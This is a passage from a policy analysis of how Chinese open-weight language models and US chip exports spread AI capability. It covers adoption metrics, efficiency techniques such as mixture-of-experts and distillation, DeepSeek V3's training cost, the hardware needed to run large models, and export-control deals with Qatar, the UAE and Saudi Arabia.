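The timing suggests some state involvement. The launch came one day before Xi's speech, and DigiChina calls it "seemingly coordinated". Beijing's city government publicised the model the day after the speech. But a company has its own reasons to launch at the country's biggest AI event, and Moonshot had also published K2 in July the year before. Samm Sacks, a researcher who visited the conference, found Moonshot's booth relatively bare, with staff offering visitors a chance to win free tokens for following the company on social media. Officials may have influenced the date, but the period of exclusive sales, the price and the licence all suggest a company trying to earn money from its model.

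K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, processed 4.07 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 16–22 November 2026, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026), a report on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn. It ranked eighth, with about 2 per cent of the total. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), on the same site, reports that it did much better by revenue in one common category of programming work, where it took 10.1 per cent of customers' spending, second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 22 per cent.

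### Measuring adoption

#### Downloads

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files from its servers. Lambert and Brand used its data to track about 1,500 prominent language models. Between late 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China overtook the United States in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, so the Chinese lead comes mostly from one company's models.

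Estimates of China's share differ widely because analysts divide by different totals:

- Lambert and Brand's figures give China about 56 per cent of all downloads of the language models they follow.
- Hugging Face puts the Chinese share at 41 per cent over roughly the year to March 2026.
- Meinhardt and colleagues report 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, barely ahead of the American 15.8 per cent.

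The lowest estimate draws on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. The paper covers 851,000 models of every kind, including many from individuals or groups with no clear nationality, and its data end before much of Qwen's growth.

All of these figures include some activity that has little to do with adoption. Automated software tests, for example, may download the same small model repeatedly. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By 23 May 2026, one 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had 206.8 million downloads, compared with 24.8 million for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and 11.7 million for Kimi K2.5. The counts for large models matter more for judging misuse because those models are usually the most capable.

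Download counts also leave out much of a model's use. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the count. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and many Chinese users get models from a different site, ModelScope.

Company announcements need particular care. In August 2026, Alibaba said that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported that this took six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, instead describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It puts Hugging Face's own counts for 2026 at 2.045 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

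#### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made by modifying an existing one. Making and publishing one takes more effort than downloading a file, so derivatives are a better sign than downloads are that people have chosen to build on a model. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Lambert and Brand exclude models with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage another model for use on personal computers. They still find that 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10 per cent in November 2023.

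Many derivatives are only compressed copies, and most have few users. About 86 per cent of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to theCUBE Research. The count of derivatives also leaves out modified models that their makers keep private. These include most of the models that companies build for internal use and probably most of those that criminals build, since criminals have little reason to publish their work.

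#### Usage on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures measure use more directly because they count the text that models process. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. The remaining 38 per cent went to lower-ranked models, some of which may also be Chinese.

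A large share of tokens doesn't necessarily mean many customers or much revenue. Two cheap DeepSeek models accounted for more than 80 trillion of the 111 trillion tokens, and a single automated program can use more text in a day than thousands of people. Free offers can also inflate the figures. On 1 August, DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed 8 trillion tokens on another platform, OpenCode, and TechNode reports that 5 trillion of them came from free trials.

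Heavy use also doesn't show that customers have become dependent on a supplier. Meta's share among open models on OpenRouter fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27 per cent by January. In early December 2026, a DeepSeek model still ranked first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens a week, even after a fall of 28 per cent.

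OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through it, so its figures exclude anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. This is the biggest omission and the one that matters most for proliferation, because nobody can cut off those users' access.

### Who adopts the models, and why

These measures don't show what users do with the models, but individual cases provide some evidence. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. Alibaba says Qwen3 supports 119 languages, which is valuable in a region that large American developers have often served poorly. Meinhardt and colleagues think the choice could also bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud business. American companies make similar choices. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbots because it is cheap and performs about as well as leading American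 models.

In Uganda, the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Qwen 3 but switched to Gemma, an open model from Google, for newer work. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) explains that Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and handle speech as well as text, which helps where many people can't read. Munga argues that African developers choose models for their cost, availability and the control they offer, and that using a Chinese model should not be read as choosing China.

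The switch also shows why an adoption figure can exaggerate the effect of any one release. If Alibaba had never published Qwen 3, the Ugandan developer might have started with Gemma or an older Llama model. If so, the Chinese release changed the quality, cost or timing of the project, but not whether it happened.

Users of open-weight models can still depend on foreign companies. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and customers who use them this way rely on Huawei's computers. Some governments want more control. Taiwan is developing a language model on local data to reduce its reliance on Chinese ones. South Korea has chosen five companies to build competitive national models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Korean developers are now among the suppliers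 that a US–China agreement would not cover.

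## Tracing cheaper and smaller models

Few third parties own hardware that can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so many get an advanced capability only when a developer later reproduces it in a model that costs less to run. American chip controls make it harder to judge how far the rivalry is responsible for these cheaper models. Some observers think the controls forced Chinese developers to become efficient, and so helped make powerful AI cheap for everyone.

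### How developers save computing power and memory

An ordinary network uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such model. In most of its layers, a small component called a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One more expert processes every token. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token, about one in eighteen.

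Routers tend to overuse a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score and lowers that number when the expert is overloaded.

Mixture-of-experts designs save a lot of computation but no memory. The model might use any of its experts for the next token, so the operator has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded. This suits a company that serves thousands of customers from one large cluster much better than it suits a person with one computer.

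Lower numerical precision saves memory. A weight stored in 8 bits takes up half as much memory as one stored in 16. Chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and says that nobody had shown this to work on so large a model before. After training, anyone who has the weights can round them further without the developer's help or permission. They are often rounded to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number, and the model loses some accuracy.

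A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. It uses all the earlier tokens to write each new one, so the computer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. DeepSeek's method instead stores one much shorter list, c = Wh, where h is the list of numbers that represents the token and W is a matrix of fixed weights. It also stores a small record of the token's position, and multiplies c by two other matrices whenever it needs the keys and values. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this reduces the memory needed by up to 93.3 per cent. At that rate, a long document that would otherwise need 30 gigabytes of this memory would need about two.

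Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's developer can collect the lines of reasoning that led the teacher to correct answers and train on them directly. This saves on the expensive trial and error that the teacher's developer needed to find them.

Epoch AI's data suggest how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with about 32 billion parameters scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Four months later, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 62 per cent. By May 2025, a model trained this way with only 8 billion parameters scored 61 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini the previous September. Part of that last gain came from a better starting model, Qwen3.

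### What DeepSeek V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first American export controls. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final training stage took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million.

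The technical report states that this figure excludes earlier research and the experiments that DeepSeek ran to choose its architecture, algorithms and data. The figure is based on the rental price of chips, so it also leaves out researchers' salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million at $20,000 each, which is a low price for an advanced AI chip. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models to train V3 in reasoning, and the total appears to leave out the cost of training that R1 model.

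DeepSeek therefore could not have built V3 from nothing for $5.6 million. But the figure may be a fair estimate of what a competent developer would pay to copy it, because DeepSeek published its working design and the developer wouldn't need to repeat the failed experiments. The developer would still need skilled engineers, suitable data and about 2,000 chips for two months. A medium-sized technology company or a fairly small state could manage that, but very few criminal groups could.

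### Why the richest developers can stay ahead

Falling costs do not necessarily bring third parties closer to the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware prices determine how much computation the money buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine the performance the developer gets from that computation, p = f_a(b). Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), and better hardware and better algorithms both raise it for any given i.

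Reaching a given level of performance now costs less, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Four years later, DeepSeek trained a model for $5.6 million and rated it as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was far more capable than GPT-3.

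The same improvements also help the developers that spend most, so those developers should continue to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The basic model holds each developer's spending constant, but the leaders have kept spending more. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of that training 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

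The leaders' advantage matters less for misuse than for commerce. A company may lose customers if its rival's model is slightly better. But if a model is capable enough to help someone carry out an attack, it remains just as useful to the attacker when better models exist elsewhere, unless defenders use those models to find and fix weaknesses first. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but, like Amodei, are doubtful about biology. They also note that some specialised biological models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. Dangerous abilities in such models might therefore not appear first at the richest laboratories.

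Publishing weights changes the argument further, as the paper acknowledges, because anyone who downloads a model has to pay only for running it.

### How fast the cost of running models is falling

Epoch AI has made the best-known estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Its researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost fell on average by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

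Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. A task that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost $100 in about 1.8 years at the average rate of 13-fold a year (log 100 ÷ log 13), but in three years at the slower rate.

Other methods give different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer. The yearly rate also depends on the choice of tests. It moved by 0.49 log points when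 Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

The two estimates differ so much partly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. The 13-fold figure is the better guide for someone who needs one narrow ability and will switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. It probably exaggerates the savings for anyone attempting a long, complicated project, where a model may make repeated attempts and a person has to check the results.

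The economist Alex Tabarrok uses Epoch AI's estimate in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) to argue that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability. This makes sense for ordinary customers, who may have less reason to choose an open model if a closed one costs almost nothing. It is less reassuring about misuse, because GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model and a criminal may prefer to pay more for an open model that nobody supervises.

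### Who can run what

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in practical ability may be longer.

Models released since then that fit on one card include a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from April 2026. But the same card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost $3,800 or more by mid-2026, according to the AI bench, a buying guide for hobbyists. The largest open models have also become much too big for it. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open model from Z.ai, in roughly 18 months. If he is right, the delay for people with one gaming card may now be well over a year, because GLM-5.2 itself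 trailed the best closed models.

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes, which takes at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 30 billion parameters, also at 4 bits, needs 15 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer graphics card.

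| Hardware | What fits at about 4 bits per parameter | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card with 24 to 32 gigabytes | About 30 billion parameters | An individual |
| One server with eight 80-gigabyte chips | DeepSeek V3 or R1, 671 billion parameters (336 gigabytes) | A small company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group |
| Three such servers | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | A larger company or a state, or anyone who can rent them |

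Running a model takes more memory than this. Model files usually keep some weights at higher precision, so one 30-billion-parameter model takes 17 gigabytes. K3's published files, at 1.56 terabytes, would need 20 chips. The stored keys and values take additional memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

Serving many customers quickly takes far more hardware than running the model for a private user, who doesn't need that speed. At 8 bits per parameter, V3 would fit on nine 80-gigabyte chips, but DeepSeek uses groups of 32 chips to process customers' prompts. To write the replies, it puts only two of the routed experts on each chip, which works out to 144 chips.

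A patient user can also manage with less hardware than the table suggests. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the rest can stay in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but much cheaper. *Running Large DeepSeek Models Locally with RTX 5090 and AMD Epyc* describes a hobbyist who ran a DeepSeek model with 151 gigabytes of weights at about 24 tokens a second, using one gaming card and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. This is one user's unverified account, but the speed is plausible. It is faster than most people read, though an automated agent would need almost 12 hours to write a million tokens.

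A group can rent the chips to run K3 instead of buying them. In late November 2026, Nvidia's B300 chip, which has 288 gigabytes of memory, cost $7.19 an hour to rent. Eight of them have more than enough memory to hold K3 and cost about $58 an hour. That price would stop few organised groups, although the provider can still cut off their access.

### Did chip controls make Chinese developers efficient?

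If the controls caused the efficiency, an American attempt to slow China down has helped spread AI to everyone else. DeepSeek's engineering offers some evidence that they did. The H800's slow connections leave chips waiting for data from one another, and the company wrote its own communication software so that nearly all the exchanges happened while the chips were calculating. A developer with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this. But DeepSeek's technical report gives an ordinary commercial reason for the model's overall design, the pursuit of "strong model performance and economical costs".

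Companies with plenty of chips have been making the same savings. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that France's Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in late 2023 that used 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time. Google researchers had published a very large mixture-of-experts model before the controls existed. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, beating the September Qwen model, which was twice its size. OpenAI, which has some of the world's largest computing resources, achieved the 725-fold drop in cost. The trend is also older than the controls. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months.

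Even the richest developers value efficiency because it lets them serve more customers or train a better model with the same chips. Export controls probably influenced which efficiency improvements Chinese engineers worked on first, and perhaps how hard they worked on them, but commercial incentives alone would have produced the main techniques.

Efficiency has not made up for the lack of chips either. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Some chips do get past the controls. Trade data reported by Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion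 of chips to China through Malaysia.

#### The delays of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences when Chinese companies use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. A week later, Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing capacity abroad. Tencent has also said its next model will be late, according to *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026).

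One of Reuters' sources said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation.

A dispute over copying began when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions for covert, industrial-scale copying, but not a ban on distillation itself. Every AI laboratory uses the technique, and anyone who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data. He also thinks Washington exaggerates the importance of distillation. The main advance in DeepSeek's R1, for example, came from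 a change in how the company rewarded the model during training. He expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

The delay to GLM-5.5 fits his prediction and suggests the slowdown could matter. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. The chip rule was only a week old, so most of its effects were still forecasts. Its effects would also be hard to separate from those of the action against distillation, since the two came at about the same time.

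Even so, the delays suggest that chip scarcity does not help Chinese developers overall. With more chips, they could combine their efficient methods with larger training runs. Compared with the commercial case, the controls have therefore probably delayed the strongest Chinese models, including some of the capability that third parties could download.

They may also have made it easier to run the models that do get released. On 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.4 would need five 80-gigabyte chips, while a model with 3 trillion parameters would need 19. If Z.ai's comparison is right and the weights are public, one ordinary AI server can now run a model as capable as those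 that would need up to three.

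## Tracing exports of chips, data centres and full AI systems

A single server can run a downloaded model for a small private project, but a government needs thousands of chips to give every ministry a strong model or to train its own. American companies design most of the best chips. Exporting them often requires government permission, so chip deals give clearer evidence of official motives than releases of model weights do.

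### How to read an export deal

The number of chips announced in an export deal is a poor measure of what a country gains. For example, the United States and Qatar announced an agreement on 23 November 2026. Under it, Washington will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That figure is the maximum permitted, and someone still has to buy the chips, install them and find the electricity to run them.

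Control of the site also matters. Only 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. American companies will operate the data centres that hold the other 200,000, so Qatar can use those chips only on terms an American company accepts.

A data centre's users can be in other countries. A bank in Nairobi or a laboratory in Beijing could rent chips in Doha over the internet, so the list of permitted customers can matter more than the data centre's location. The Qatar deal includes requirements on physical and remote access, and "know your customer" rules that require the operator to establish who is really renting the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, will monitor compliance.

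The last thing to check is whether the supplier can cut off the buyer's access. Suppliers can do this easily with rented capacity but not with chips they have already delivered, although an embargo would still deny the buyer new chips and perhaps software support. Spreading deliveries over several years gives the exporter some leverage, because it can withhold later chips if the buyer misuses earlier ones.

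### American policy since January 2025

In its final days the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and on the weights of the strongest closed models, but relaxed it for some countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners were exempt. China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban. All other countries, including the Gulf states and some members of the European Union, could import chips only up to various caps and after strict checks on the users. Data-centre operators could get easier terms by meeting American standards, including a plan to limit Chinese equipment. The largest American cloud companies had to keep at least half their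 computing capacity in the United States.

Rhodium Group inferred that the rule was meant to keep frontier training in the United States and trusted countries, shut China out, and make everyone else dependent on American infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. The rivalry with China would therefore have reduced the chip supply to dozens of countries not involved in it.

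The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) recounts that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that there would be no replacement. BIS formally rescinded the rule that November. Older licence requirements remained in force throughout, including those for the UAE and for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, so counting the withdrawal as a large new flow of chips would be wrong.

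#### The export programme

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote full-stack exports, which are packages of chips, data-centre services, models, security and applications sold to foreign customers. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, argues that the United States must lead in AI "to reduce global reliance on systems from adversarial nations".

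The rules of the resulting American AI Exports Program follow the same aim. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required companies to identify their foreign competitors in each target market. Officials would generally look more favourably on markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a "country of concern", a category that includes China. No package could contain a Chinese open-weight model or involve a Chinese subcontractor. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value was supposed to be American. A foreign company could be the main supplier of hardware or models only by special exception, and only in its own country.

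This is about as direct as evidence gets that the race is a motive, since by definition the programme would not exist in the commercial case. It is much less certain that the programme has changed what anyone buys.

The programme began in October 2025, but its rollout was late and sometimes confused, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications. Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more. On 16 November the Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia. The 19 companies leading them include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). By then the programme had a new name, American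 SI Exports, because a presidential order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

American diplomats now offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages. Designation can bring referrals for federal finance and faster review of export licences, but it guarantees neither. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

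A customer can buy a full-stack package without receiving any chips. Salesforce, an American business-software company, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use its own and other companies' models, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A ministry that buys this gets a service that Salesforce can monitor and withdraw, so the risk of misuse is very different from when servers are exported.

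Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it hardly needed the programme to find foreign customers. Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warned in June against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, and urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft instead. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, adds that the government might claim such deals as political victories. The designations were less than three weeks old in early December, so they had had little time to cause any sales.

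### The Gulf agreements

The largest hardware deals came from direct talks between governments. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, more than any other outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, leads the consortium building the first gigawatt with American partners. A preliminary US–UAE agreement allowed for the export of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

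Permission to export the chips came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, to receive up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 to install about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of the year.

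| Recipient | Number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 | Authorised in November 2025; G42 has not needed licences since July 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 | Authorised in November 2025 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | About 27,000 | Installation planned from late 2026 |
| QAI, Qatar | Up to 100,000 | Washington has agreed to authorise them through 2028 |
| American operators in Qatar | Up to 200,000 | Washington has agreed to authorise them through 2028 |

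All these figures describe permissions or plans, not chips in operation. Humain's 27,000 chips may also be part of its 35,000, so adding the rows together could count some chips twice. Announcements in gigawatts are even harder to interpret. Humain's plan allows up to 84 megawatts for its 27,000 chips, or about 3.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could power about 320,000 chips, roughly nine times as many as the US authorised for G42 in 2025.

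#### The UAE's new status

In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE. A new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets three kinds of recipient import advanced chips without a licence. The first is UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. The second is American companies and their local subsidiaries; *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The third is G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or win approval again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means.

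Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence for these chips, and approved recipients remain subject to controls on forbidden uses and users. But officials no longer review shipments to the approved companies case by case. They had argued over G42's earlier licences, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system gives the administration no opportunity for that debate.

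China is only part of the reason for this decision. The main reasons given in the rule for the UAE's treatment are the country's help against Iran, its role as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, suspects a less public motive. She says the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, which she calls "the Trump crypto company".

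The loosening of controls also does not show that the race has increased the Gulf's supply of chips. In the commercial case, Nvidia would not have needed a strategic licence to sell there. Humain wanted 600,000 chips and Washington authorised 35,000, which suggests that controls held sales back, although Humain might not have been able to pay for, power or obtain 600,000. The race probably delayed the chips and led Washington to attach conditions to them, then gave American officials a reason to approve them before China could offer an alternative. Compared with a restraint case, the exports count as effects of the race only if Washington and Beijing would have agreed to limit hardware sales, which an agreement about releasing models might not cover.

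### Diversion and remote access

An unapproved user can gain access to chips in two ways. One is diversion, where someone passes the hardware on, as when a dealer in Malaysia resells servers to a buyer in China. The other is remote access, where the chips stay in place and the user runs work on them over the internet. Customs officers can, at least in principle, find a smuggled server, but they cannot see who rents time on one remotely.

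American controls long concentrated on shipments. An exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore, for example, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a local operator. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap, and it has already affected the plans of Z.ai and Moonshot. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China. An operator that starts serving such a customer later also needs a licence, and operators already serving one have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

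The same rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their exports. A Brazilian bank can therefore get computing power more easily from an American company's data centre in Brazil than by importing its own chips. This protects against diversion and also happens to favour American cloud companies.

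These safeguards are aimed mostly at China. An operator that checks its customers thoroughly might also catch a criminal group or a sanctioned state, but a small group needs too few chips to trigger a test based on large volumes. Customer checks also cannot stop misuse by the owner of the chips, which would be the UAE's armed forces if they bought servers under the July rule.

### What 100,000 chips could train

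The ability to train a strong model depends on how many calculations the chips can do in a reasonable time. Suppose that QAI had installed its full 100,000 chips, that each could do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the training run used 40 per cent of that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total would be:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

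By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek V3, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). QAI's hypothetical run would take about 95 times as many.

Comparing QAI's run with the frontier is harder, because the leading developers seldom publish how much computation they use. The same rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. If the largest runs have since grown fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, they would have reached roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026. QAI's run would then be about a sixteenth the size of the largest, which is around 20 months of growth at that rate. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

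The assumed speed is also modest, about that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at 16-bit precision. The GB300s bound for the Gulf are about two and a half times as fast. In 90 days, 100,000 of them would perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the 35,000 that the US authorised for G42 would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶. Even one of the smaller Gulf deals could therefore support a training run dozens of times the size of DeepSeek's.

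This doesn't mean that Qatar or the UAE could produce a model dozens of times better. They would need suitable data and engineers who know how to keep a huge training run from failing. The chips would also have to be close together, connected by very fast links, and free of other work for three months. QAI's chips won't all arrive until 2028. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 25 times larger in two years, though shortages of money and electricity may slow that growth.

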